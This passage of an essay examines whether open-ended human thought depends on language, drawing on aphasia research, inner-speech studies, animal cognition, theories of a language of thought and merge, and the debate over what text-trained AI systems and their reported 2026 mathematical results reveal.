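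*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment ...* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. All had damage on the left side of the brain. When the patients arranged pictures to tell a story, those with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage. The two groups did about equally well at matching photographs of faces.

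Baldo and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a rule for sorting cards. The examiner says only whether each choice is correct, and sometimes changes the rule without warning. The 46 patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six stages, compared with 4.4 for the 35 patients without it. Patients who understood speech better also did better on the test (*r* = 0.46), so comprehension accounted for about 21% of the variation in sorting that the other measured factors left unexplained.

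Kean and colleagues reply that the brain areas for language and for other kinds of thinking are close together, so a stroke often damages both. In the story-picture study, the patients with aphasia had, on average, more than four times as much damage. Adjusting for the amount of damage helps, but it doesn't show which areas the stroke destroyed.

The claim that aphasia affects reasoning in particular is also weaker than it looks. Patients also had to spot what was missing from a drawing, a task that required less reasoning. Those with aphasia scored 49% and those without it 69%, a difference that was not significant after the adjustments. But the researchers analysed the tasks separately, so they did not show that the gap was larger for reasoning. Compared with healthy people their age, five of the 37 patients with aphasia were seriously impaired at arranging stories and seven at spotting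 missing parts.

One person with severe aphasia who clearly reasons well is enough to refute the claim that language is necessary for reasoning, so such cases matter more to that claim than any correlation. But they don't settle whether language usually helps. Two men can reason well without grammar even if most people would reason somewhat worse without it. It is hard to tell from stroke patients whether most people would, because damage to nearby brain areas could also impair their reasoning.

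Baldo and colleagues also report a case that brain damage doesn't explain, that of a deaf woman known as Chelsea. She had almost no language until she was 32, when she received hearing aids and began lessons. She learned many words but very little grammar, and said things like "They are buy the grapes". On a pattern test, she solved all the puzzles that just required completing a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that required working out relations. S.A. and G.S. did very well on a similar test, although they too had little grammar.

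One possible explanation is that the men learned to reason with the help of language before they lost it, which Chelsea never had the chance to do. This would support the developmental version of the claim. But Chelsea also had no formal education until she was 32, which might explain her results. A short education doesn't explain them, because her parents had only reached sixth and ninth grade and still scored normally.

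### Blocking inner speech

Researchers can also study healthy adults while interfering with their use of language. *Verbal interference paradigms*, a 2022 review by Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan, covers 101 such studies. It concludes that inner speech probably helps people remember and categorise things that are easy to name, remind themselves what to do, and keep track of intermediate results in mental arithmetic. It found less evidence that inner speech helps people combine information from different senses, reason about visual details that are hard to name, or understand other minds.

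Kean and colleagues think these studies don't show that people reason in language. Researchers should compare verbal interference with an equally hard non-verbal task, and show that the verbal task harms performance significantly more. They should also show that the non-verbal task disrupts something else, to confirm that it is demanding enough. Many studies don't do all of this.

Research on false beliefs shows why interference tasks should be matched for difficulty. According to *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought*, one experiment found that only verbal interference disrupted people's understanding of false beliefs. When other researchers matched the tasks' difficulty more closely, verbal and nonverbal interference were similarly disruptive.

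It is also unclear what verbal interference blocks. Kean and colleagues note that repeating syllables or single words mainly uses the brain areas for producing and hearing speech, not the language network. If repetition worsens performance, that might be because people rehearse sounds to help them remember, rather than because they reason in sentences. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a 2026 review, finds that researchers use many versions of the repetition task, which makes their results harder to compare.

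The experiment in which adults reproduced a number of flashing dots avoids much of this criticism, because its verbal and spatial tasks were equally hard for each person. Kean and colleagues can accept that words helped there, because they allow that people use words, digits and diagrams to store the partial results of their thinking. They compare words used this way to notes on paper, and see no evidence yet that words work better than other symbols.

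Another test is to study people who rarely talk to themselves silently. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse on a verbal memory test and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although earlier researchers had suggested that people silently remind themselves which task comes next. People with little inner speech may use other kinds of reminder.

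We would expect this if inner speech is one useful method among several. It is weaker evidence about whether people think in sentences, because they may misjudge how often they talk to themselves, and because Carruthers's theory allows people to use a sentence's structure without imagining its sound.

Losing inner speech suddenly could be more disruptive than never having had much. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, whom Baldo and colleagues quote, remembered a "dramatic silence" in her head after a left-sided stroke. She said she could no longer think in the same way but could still think in pictures. Baldo and colleagues suspect that disordered inner speech explains why many people with aphasia reason poorly. Other people with aphasia keep their inner speech. In a pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants reported using it often, and one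 described seeing words as if on a teleprompter. People with mild aphasia may therefore still have inner speech, which is another reason that studying them can't show whether reasoning requires language.

### Does separate mean independent?

Lupyan and colleagues accept that the adult brain processes language separately, but deny that this makes the rest of thought independent of language. They suggest that as people become fluent, their processing of sounds and grammar becomes more specialised and moves into its own brain areas. This could happen even if learning a language had also changed how people categorise, compare and count.

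They make a similar argument about vision, which nobody thinks takes place in words. In a 2013 experiment by Lupyan and Emily Ward, hearing a word made people more likely to see an object that would otherwise have been invisible to them. If language can affect vision without being its medium, it might affect reasoning in the same way.

Their argument is right about development. People can learn an idea through language and later use it without language, and a brain scan taken while they use it would not show how they learned it. Kean and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that language can help people learn abstract ideas, but add that people also learn ideas by looking at things, which doesn't mean that they think with their visual system.

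Fedorenko and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that language is essential for development. First, the language network is already separate from areas for other kinds of thinking by about age four. Second, deaf people who spent years without language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build a rich understanding of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

The evidence from children's brains has the same weakness as the evidence from adults. By four, a hearing child has had years of conversation, so thinking outside the language network could already rely on concepts learned from words. The more relevant evidence, from deaf people, makes it very unlikely that complex thought in general requires early language, but it doesn't rule out effects on particular abilities, such as exact counting and understanding false beliefs.

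Lupyan and colleagues' position is also hard to test with brain scans. If language can shape an ability and then play no further part in it, a lack of language activity in adults using that ability is not evidence against the position. Evidence for it has to come from studies of learning. Some studies provide this, such as the experiments in which relational words helped three-year-olds find a sticker, but they cover only a few tasks and often show that words sped up learning, not that they made it possible.

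### What remains of the claim

The universal version, that all propositional thought requires language, is false. The limited version, at least if it says that adults need grammar, also fails for arithmetic, finding abstract rules and completing patterns, since people with severe aphasia have succeeded at all three. Fedorenko and colleagues add planning, navigation, reasoning about causes and understanding beliefs, and say that no one has yet found a kind of thinking that requires language in adults. Someone may still find one, and pure deduction would be a good place to look, because people with severe aphasia have not yet taken a non-verbal test of it.

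A modest form of the facilitation version still holds. Words help adults remember, count and stay on task, but other symbols and mental images can often serve the same purposes.

Research on adults does little to test the developmental and inherited-concepts versions, which matter most for open-endedness. When S.A. multiplied numbers after aphasia took away his grammar, he could still use numerals that earlier generations had invented and a method he had presumably learned as a child who could speak.

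## What else could explain why human thought is so open-ended?

If adults can find abstract rules and do arithmetic after losing their grammar, they must be thinking in something other than sentences. Whatever that is might explain why people are so versatile. It could be an inner code that is older than speech, or a single mental operation that produces both sentences and thoughts. People may also be unusually good at reasoning about relations, or have more mental capacity than other animals. Or perhaps individuals owe most of their range to discoveries that other people made and passed on, and are not especially versatile on their own.

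### An inner code older than speech

Jerry Fodor gave the classic arguments for a language of thought in a 1975 book of that name. One is about learning words. A child who guesses that "bachelor" applies to unmarried men must make the guess in some code other than the language the child is still learning. Fodor concluded that people are born with an inner code at least as expressive as any language they will ever speak.

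His other argument, which he developed with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This makes sense if people build thoughts from reusable parts, but it would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a separate unit, like a sentence in a tourist's phrasebook.

The argument from learning implies, awkwardly, that people are born with every concept they can't define in simpler terms. Fodor accepted that these included concepts such as "carburettor". The argument from systematicity is more convincing, but it shows only that thoughts have parts. As Kean and colleagues point out, melodies and computer programs also consist of parts arranged in hierarchies, so this structure doesn't show which code people think in.

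An inner code also can't explain what is special about humans if other animals have one. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn and co-authors (2023) list six features of a language of thought and conjecture that they occur together even in thought without language. Carey (2023) replies that there is no good evidence that thought without language includes one basic inference, "A or B; not A; therefore B", and that animals and infants probably don't make logical inferences. Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon (2021) had reported that monkeys can reason this way. Such results are hard to interpret, because an animal that finds one of two cups empty may try the other without inferring that the food must be there.

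Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues avoid this problem in *Symbols and mental programs* (2022) by proposing that only humans have inner languages of this kind. They think that people have several, for domains such as mathematics, music and shape, and that these use different brain circuits from natural language. Each has a small set of symbols and lets people put instructions inside other instructions, as programmers do.

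Their clearest evidence comes from sequences of locations on an octagon. Each sequence visited all eight corners, which is more than people can usually hold in working memory. People made errors more than half the time when the order was irregular, but did much better when it had a pattern. With the corners numbered 1 to 8 around the octagon, one pattern is the zigzag 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. It is hard to remember as a list, but a short program produces it: go to the mirror-image corner, then do the same from the next corner, four times in all. Tracing two squares requires one program inside another, "repeat twice: (repeat four times: turn 90 degrees)".

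A sequence's minimum description length, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, predicted how hard people found the sequence to remember. After seeing three to five locations, people could anticipate the rest of a regular sequence. Preschoolers and Mundurukú speakers with little or no schooling could do this too. In brain scans, activity in several parietal and frontal areas increased with the length of the program, but fell when a sequence was too irregular to compress.

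Dehaene and colleagues also suggest that separate codes could produce wide-ranging thought because an expression that a person forms in one inner language can become a basic symbol in another. Open-ended thought also requires people to acquire codes for subjects as new as chess or tax law, and it is less clear how they do this.

### Baboons, crows and squares

The claim that only humans have these codes relies heavily on an odd-one-out task. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues displayed six four-sided shapes, one with a corner in the wrong place. The displacement was always the same size, but people found the odd shape much more easily when the shapes were regular, like squares. According to *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* (2025), this was also true of children and of Himba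 people in Namibia with no formal Western-style education. Baboons did not find the odd shape more easily when the shapes were regular, even after extensive training.

A neural network that imitates the visual system could account for the baboons' choices. The researchers needed a model that also represented discrete properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, to account for people's choices. They concluded that humans use symbols even to perceive a shape as simple as a square.

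Two carrion crows have since done what the baboons didn't. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained them to peck the odd shape out of six, but the training never included a four-sided shape among other four-sided shapes. In the first 60 trials that did, one crow was right 48% of the time and the other 57%, compared with 17% by chance. They also did better with more regular shapes, even in the early trials. Mathias Sablé-Meyer told NHPR's *A crow's math skills include geometry* (2025) why the contrast was striking: "Baboons are so much closer to us and we trained them so much more."

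The crows had an easier task, however. The odd shape in their test had one corner moved by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% in the baboons' test. The crows also had to meet a stricter standard in training, which may have taught them to look more carefully. The baboons might have shown the same pattern under those conditions.

*Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys* (Li, Boni and colleagues, 2026) challenges the original interpretation more directly. The researchers reanalysed the 2021 data to estimate how strongly five properties, including symmetry and right angles, influenced each group's choices. This "symbolic weight" was 1.06 for Himba adults, 0.65 for French preschoolers and 0.62 for the baboons. A purely visual model predicted the choices almost as well once the researchers turned all the shapes to the same orientation. The difference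 may therefore be that people are better at recognising a shape in any orientation, rather than that they alone use symbols.

The weights are not a simple measure of ability. When the researchers gave eight monkeys and two groups of people a new matching task, Tsimane' adults had a weight of 0.51, about the same as the monkeys' 0.50 and below the American preschoolers' 0.89. A positive weight also doesn't show that a baboon composes mental programs. Still, the shape studies no longer support a sharp line between humans with symbols and animals without them. In *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2026) themselves describe the data on other primates as scarce.

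### One operation behind sentences and thoughts

Noam Chomsky thinks a single operation explains both the structure of sentences and the range of human thought. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which he co-wrote, calls this operation "merge". It forms a set from two items. Merging "the" with "apples" gives {the, apples}, and merging "ate" with the result gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Because merge can apply to its own output, a person with a limited vocabulary can form an unlimited number of structures.

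Merge also explains why a word can have two positions in a sentence. In "Guess what boys eat", "what" comes before "boys" but is also the thing the boys eat. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}}, then combines this structure with "what", which is already inside it. Speakers usually pronounce only the copy at the front, which makes sentences harder to parse. That would be strange in a system designed for communication, but the two positions follow automatically if merge can apply to anything.

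On this view, language is mainly an internal system. Merge combines concepts into a language of thought, and speech and sign express the results. Bolhuis and colleagues think merge appeared in a single, rapid step. Anatomically modern humans lived about 200,000 years ago, but the earliest objects they accept as symbolic, such as shell beads, are only about 100,000 years old. Children from any population can learn any language, which suggests that the ability hasn't changed since it appeared.

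The archaeological evidence is thin. Dehaene and colleagues cite a shell from Java on which *Homo erectus* engraved a zigzag about 540,000 years ago. The zigzag may be a sign of symbolic thought, which would make such thought much older than Chomsky and colleagues suppose. If it isn't, one argument for ancient mental programs is weaker.

A simple definition doesn't guarantee a simple origin either. Martins and Boeckx argue in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that merge, a single step in the theory, may correspond to many steps in the brain or the genome. Berwick and Chomsky reply in *All or nothing* that these critics accept merge as the basic operation and don't challenge their specific proposal for how the brain carries it out. This answers part of the objection, but the number of evolutionary steps remains unknown. Even Ian Tattersall, who co-wrote the 2014 paper with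 Berwick and Chomsky, objects in *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* to the idea that merge first served thought and only later became connected to speech. He finds two stages oddly complicated for a theory based on simplicity.

Fedorenko and colleagues' evidence from brain scans and aphasia seems to contradict Chomsky's view. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that this evidence concerns how people use language (performance), not their underlying knowledge of it (competence). Some people have normal language but can't read, and nobody concludes from this that reading evolved as a separate faculty. Similarly, people with aphasia may have lost a way of using language but kept the system that structures their thoughts. He also thinks language can shape thoughts unconsciously, so people who report no inner voice are not counterexamples.

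The distinction is reasonable, but Watumull uses it to make his view almost untestable. He writes that no psychological or neurobiological experiment can falsify what we know from introspection, that putting a thought into words and creating it go together. He also defines language very broadly, as a "Universal Generative Faculty" that can combine words, musical notes or numbers. By this definition, a man who multiplies after losing his grammar is still using language, and much of the disagreement with Fedorenko and colleagues becomes one about what "language" means.

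The remaining factual question is whether people have one combining system or several. If there is only one, damage to it should impair grammar, arithmetic and music together. Severe aphasia can destroy grammar and spare arithmetic, which favours several systems. Watumull could answer that the damage affects only the connection between the shared system and words. To support that answer, researchers would need to find patients who lose the ability to combine symbols of every kind while keeping their memory and attention.

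### A gift for relations, or just more capacity?

Charles Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli called this "Darwin's mistake" in a 2008 paper with that title. They accept that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike. They argue that only humans can reinterpret these as abstract relations in which things play roles, and then compare one system of relations with another. For example, a falling apple and the orbiting Moon look nothing alike, but a physicist can see that gravity plays the same role in both.

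Their best evidence is that animals seem to have the same limitation in many areas, including rules, causes, spatial relations and other minds. They also suggest that some animals that appeared to compare relations may have matched pairs by how varied they were. An animal might match AA with BB because both pairs look uniform. One measure of variety is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each kind of item. It is 0 for a pair of identical items and 1 for a pair of different ones. The crows and baboons that later passed the test without symbol training may have relied on variety in this way.

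Unlike Gentner, Penn and his co-authors doubt that language accounts for much of the difference between human and animal thought, partly because people with severe aphasia can still reason. But they describe this difference better than they explain its origin. Their theory is also hard to refute, because its defenders can reinterpret each animal success as perception.

Humans may instead have more of a capacity that other animals share. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that expanded information capacity gave rise to uniquely human intelligence. An increase in capacity can look like a new kind of ability. For example, judging that A is to B as C is to D requires keeping two relations and four items in mind. An animal that can handle only one relation at a time will fail completely, but a modest increase in memory might let its descendants succeed.

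Li and colleagues think their results fit this explanation, because monkeys and preschoolers overlap while adults make sharper distinctions. The crows are harder to explain, because they have done better than baboons on both shapes and relations with far smaller brains, though the tests differed. Capacity must therefore mean something other than brain size, and its defenders need to measure it separately from the abilities it is supposed to explain. Capacity also doesn't explain why people with modern anatomy went so long without farming, writing or mathematics. Explaining that requires looking at what people learn from one another.

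### Knowledge that accumulates

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy one another closely enough to preserve an improvement, so the next generation can start from there. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasises how little any individual could work out alone. On this view, a large, well-connected population solves problems that none of its members could solve, and language matters mainly because it makes copying fast and accurate.

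Dennett describes how this might have developed from simpler kinds of learning. Some organisms have only what natural selection built into them. Others try out actions and repeat the ones that work. More sophisticated animals test actions in their heads first, so they avoid some fatal errors. Humans can also test ideas using tools that other people designed, including words. He notes that ordinary people now understand ideas that the geniuses of their grandparents' generation could not have thought of. Genes have barely changed in that time, so the difference must come from culture.

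In a 2007 study by Tomasello, Esther Herrmann and others, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from other people and communicating with them. This suggests that humans start with a special talent for learning from others rather than a generally superior intellect. But the children could already talk, so the study can't separate a social talent from the effects of language.

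Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland who knew how to make important tools. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fish spears. They still had a full language and normal brains, and they badly needed these tools, but they did not make them again until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived about 40 years later and showed them how. This is only one case, and wood was scarce, but it suggests that language and intelligence can't easily make up for the loss of inherited knowledge.

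Other animals can accumulate knowledge too, as Morgan and Feldman emphasise. Experiments published in 2024 found that bumblebees and chimpanzees could learn from trained companions how to solve puzzles that they had failed to solve alone. Copying may therefore be necessary for human open-endedness but not sufficient. Somebody also has to make each discovery, and learners have to understand it well enough to use it on new problems. Cultural accounts explain why people know far more than any one person could discover, but they don't explain as well why a child can learn algebra and a chimpanzee can't.

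Dennett suggests that everything he discussed in his lecture is beyond apes and deaf people who have no sign language. This is very doubtful, because the Nicaraguan homesigners held jobs and understood that a group has an exact size.

### Apes with symbols

If words are enough to make a mind general, apes that learn words should become much better at solving unfamiliar problems. Several projects raised apes with signs or symbols for years. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky learned about 125 signs in the 1970s, but when Herbert Terrace and his colleagues analysed recordings of him in 1979, they found little evidence of grammar. Nim's longer sequences were mostly repetition, and the longest had 16 signs, all "give", "orange", "me", "eat" or "you".

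Kanzi, a bonobo, did better at understanding. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team, he responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them unusual, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But the linguist Robert Truswell reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that when a request joined two nouns, as in "bring me the milk and the lighter", Kanzi got only 4 of 18 right, while the girl got 13 of 19. A listener can work out many requests from the key words and what usually happens, but has to group words into a phrase to understand requests like these.

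Symbols helped apes in some ways. Apes could use them to ask for things that were out of sight, and chimpanzees with tokens quickly learned to match relations. One young chimpanzee, Loulis, picked up signs from other chimpanzees. But none of the projects produced an ape that used its symbols to take on one new kind of problem after another.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a vocabulary is enough, but weaker evidence about language as a whole, because the apes never acquired a language. Bolhuis and colleagues say that chimpanzees that learned signs could not combine them hierarchically, so a defender of the language explanation can argue that the apes lacked the part of language that matters. Apes may also lack something that people need to learn language. van Kerkoerle (2023) suggests that a network specific to the human brain lets people use a symbol in both directions,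 from the word to the thing and back. In either case, exposure to language isn't enough without a mind that can use it, and most of the rival explanations are proposals about what such a mind has.

### Calls that combine

In 2025, two studies of wild apes tested whether compositionality is unique to humans. In one, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded bonobo calls and took detailed notes on the circumstances, which they used to estimate what each call and each pair of calls meant. They found four kinds of combination whose meaning was related to the meanings of their parts. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other, much as "bad" modifies "chemist" in English: a bad chemist is bad at chemistry, not bad in general, whereas a tall chemist is simply tall and a chemist.

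Cédric Girard-Buttoz and his colleagues studied 12 types of call and 16 two-call combinations used by chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. Some combinations added the two calls' meanings together, some made a call's meaning more specific, and others meant something that neither call meant alone.

Researchers can't ask an ape what it meant, so they may have mistaken a mixture of two emotional states for a phrase. If their interpretation is right, simple compositionality is not uniquely human and may be older than our species. In that case, it also can't be enough to explain open-ended thought, since bonobos and chimpanzees have it and don't do science.

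The calls are less of a problem for Chomsky's view, which depends on putting combinations inside other combinations. Twelve calls allow at most 12 × 12 = 144 ordered pairs, but if each pair could become part of a larger phrase, the number of possible phrases would be unlimited. No one has shown that apes do this in their calls. However, Schmidbauer and colleagues note that crows have a rudimentary grasp of nested structures, so nesting may not be unique to humans. Other animals do seem to lack the ability to build deeply nested structures about any subject.

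### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations make similar predictions about apes, so apes are mainly useful for testing whether symbols are sufficient for open-ended thought. Evidence from isolated groups and from people without language distinguishes between the explanations better. However, no group has ever had a full language but almost no inherited knowledge, and the Greenland Inuit lost only part of their inherited knowledge.

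| Explanation | A person without language | An ape with symbols | An isolated group with language but little inherited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language as a general tool | Struggles with most unfamiliar kinds of problem | Becomes much more versatile if it learns a full language | Starts solving many new kinds of problem within a generation or two |
| Inner codes unique to humans | Finds patterns in shape, number and sequence almost normally | Gains little, because it lacks the codes | Thinks flexibly but has few methods to work with |
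| Merge | Thinks normally if merge is intact, even without speech or sign | Learns words but can't nest them | Thinks flexibly from the start |
| Gift for relations | Draws abstract analogies | Passes simple matching tests but can't compare systems of relations | Draws analogies freely but has fewer cases to compare |
| More general capacity | Learns widely, though more slowly without teaching | Improves until it reaches the limits of its memory | Learns quickly but rediscovers little |
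| Cumulative culture | Manages what people can learn by watching, and lacks what they teach in words | Learns what its trainers teach, but its group doesn't build on it | Has simple tools and few skills until it meets other groups |
| **Evidence so far** | Homesigners lead competent lives but have trouble with exact numbers and false beliefs | Apes gain particular skills but not open-ended problem-solving | Greenland Inuit did not reinvent lost tools but readily relearned them |

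## What do AI systems trained on text show about the power of language?

Apes that learned symbols did not become open-ended problem-solvers, but no ape has learned a full language. Language models have learned many languages. Their developers gave them no built-in systems for space, number or other minds, yet they can now write software, diagnose patients and prove theorems. Lupyan and colleagues doubt that this is a coincidence and think language may do something similar for people.

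### How predicting text could teach more than words

In a paper released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* in 2026, Lupyan and colleagues start with the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It has no special machinery for language, and engineers use the same design to classify images. Before training, it can't distinguish the meaning of "Mary loves John" from that of "John loves Mary". After training on text, it handles such differences easily and also picks up much of what speakers imply. The network's design alone doesn't explain these abilities, so much of the explanation must lie in the text.

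To see how this could happen, suppose a training text says "The hall has 28 rows of 347 seats, so it can hold", and the next item is "9,716". Training penalises the model by −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the item that came next. A model that can predict only that some number will follow might spread its probability evenly over 10,000 numbers, for a penalty of about 13.3 bits. A model that can multiply might give 9,716 a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.15 bits. Over billions of sentences, training favours any internal computation that improves such predictions, whether they concern sums, the plots of stories or the effects of drugs.

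This pressure doesn't guarantee understanding, because a model can also reduce its penalty by memorising common answers. But some networks recover the structure behind their data. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could still read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Language models also recover facts about perception. In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT models' ratings of the similarity between colours reproduced the colour wheel.

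Text is an unusually rich source for an AI system to learn from because the people who wrote it had already analysed the world. A camera can record cherries and bricks, but text also records that people found it useful to call both red. Lupyan and colleagues note that people born blind similarly learn a good deal about the appearance of things from what others say.

### Three ways language might be doing the work

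Language may matter to AI systems as a source of data. In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in the journal *Science* that large models are a social technology that lets people use information others have accumulated. Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025) describes them as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". If this is all that language contributes, another record containing as much human knowledge should work just as well for training them.

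The format of language may also matter. Language represents the world in discrete symbols and combines them by rules, which might make general patterns easier to learn. If so, a network should benefit even from training on strings of symbols that contain no facts about the world.

Finally, the act of using language during reasoning may matter. Smart and Clowes (2026), in *Building AGI One Word at a Time*, emphasise that models can build on steps they have written down and can write commands for other software.

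Fedorenko and colleagues could accept that language is a good source of data, because they already think it passes on knowledge. Evidence that the format of language makes new kinds of thinking possible would be harder to reconcile with their view.

### What these systems can do in December 2026

The strongest language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their most striking achievements are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Anthropic's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying for more than 150 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal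 language that a computer can check, with no version for human readers. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library checked it the next day and declared "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but other results needed much less help. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

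Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have copied the solutions. But developers train models heavily on mathematics, so a new theorem is a new problem of a familiar kind. The variety of tasks one model can do is better evidence of open-endedness. In early 2026, a commentary in *Nature* argued that this variety already amounts to general intelligence. In *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that a machine may behave intelligently without being intelligent. That objection matters less here, because open-endedness is about which problems a solver can take on.

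A more relevant objection comes from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call a task open-ended if it has no clear test of success, whether or not it is a new kind of problem. Still, the gap is hard to explain if text alone made these systems general. People write far more about friendship, politics and management than about number theory, yet the models have advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer.

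### The sceptics' case

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, warn against assuming that a system that writes well must also think well. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to achieve things in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

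Language models acquired formal competence first. They learned that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". They also learned to handle sentences such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but they could have trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be too. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could add two-digit numbers but did badly at multiplying them.

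Models have since overcome those failures, which Mahowald and colleagues never said would be permanent. They argued that predicting words doesn't necessarily produce functional competence, and noted that developers were already turning to specialised training and external tools. They also accept that people can put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so a model can learn it from text even if it isn't linguistic in itself. Their position is close to that of Lupyan and colleagues.

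The two groups still disagree about how to divide up a model's abilities. Lupyan and colleagues accept that a model probably uses different mechanisms to make verbs agree and to diagnose patients, but deny that this makes its diagnoses independent of language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the mechanisms that five models used for different tasks. Grammatical tasks shared few components with tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts, but the grammatical tasks also shared few with one another. The models therefore didn't have an obvious counterpart to the brain's language network.

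Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, drew a much stronger conclusion in a November 2025 essay for The Verge. He argued that better language models are unlikely to match human intelligence, because human thinking is largely independent of language. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, quotes his prediction that AI will remain "a dead-metaphor machine", able to remix existing knowledge but limited to the vocabulary of its training data.

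The brain evidence doesn't support this prediction. It shows that adults can reason without the brain system that builds sentences. Language models, however, learn from public language, which includes written reasoning on almost every subject. A network that learns to continue such texts may develop something that works like reasoning, regardless of where reasoning happens in the human brain.

Riley's prediction no longer holds in mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Riley could call that a remix, but then remixing was enough to solve a problem that no one else had solved. He could also reply that people had posed the question long ago. He thinks that great scientific advances begin with dissatisfaction with existing ideas and that AI systems have no reason to feel it, and proofs of old conjectures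 don't test that claim.

Landymore also reports a calculation by the engineering professor David Cropley, who concluded that current AI designs can never exceed the creativity of an average person. Cropley assumed that the words a model is most likely to choose are the most effective and the least novel. If effectiveness is *E* and novelty is 1 − *E*, then creativity, their product, can't exceed 0.25. But a word's probability doesn't measure its usefulness, and an unexpected step in a proof can be both novel and correct. The mathematical results refute any general ceiling at the level of an average person, though they don't show whether AI can write a great novel.

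Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will never reach general intelligence. He left Meta in 2025 to build world models, which learn how the physical world behaves from data such as video. In 2023, he argued that long answers were bound to fail. If each word has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 words would stay on course about once in 22,000 attempts.

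This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Models that check and revise their work can recover, and the length of the Riemann proof shows how long an argument they can produce this way. Theorems can't settle LeCun's broader claim that text is a poor guide to the physical world.

Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper with Mahowald, offers a more developed alternative in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). Tenenbaum calls language the human superpower, but sees it as a tool of minds that are already rational. Mice have brains about a thousandth the size of ours and no language, yet they can handle objects and adapt to new situations. Infants also reason before they talk. Tenenbaum thinks brains start with an ability to model the world and choose actions, and that language later extends this ability.

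Language models start as simple pattern learners, and he thinks this explains why their abilities are so uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, a very hard contest for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

Tenenbaum favours systems in which a language model translates a description into a small program, which then simulates what might happen. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. The combined system predicted their judgements almost as well as an earlier model had predicted judgements about pictures. The language model could be small because it only had to translate. A newer prototype builds its own model of each situation. For instance, when it estimates the strength of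 athletes in a canoe race, it can take into account that one of them has just had an energy drink.

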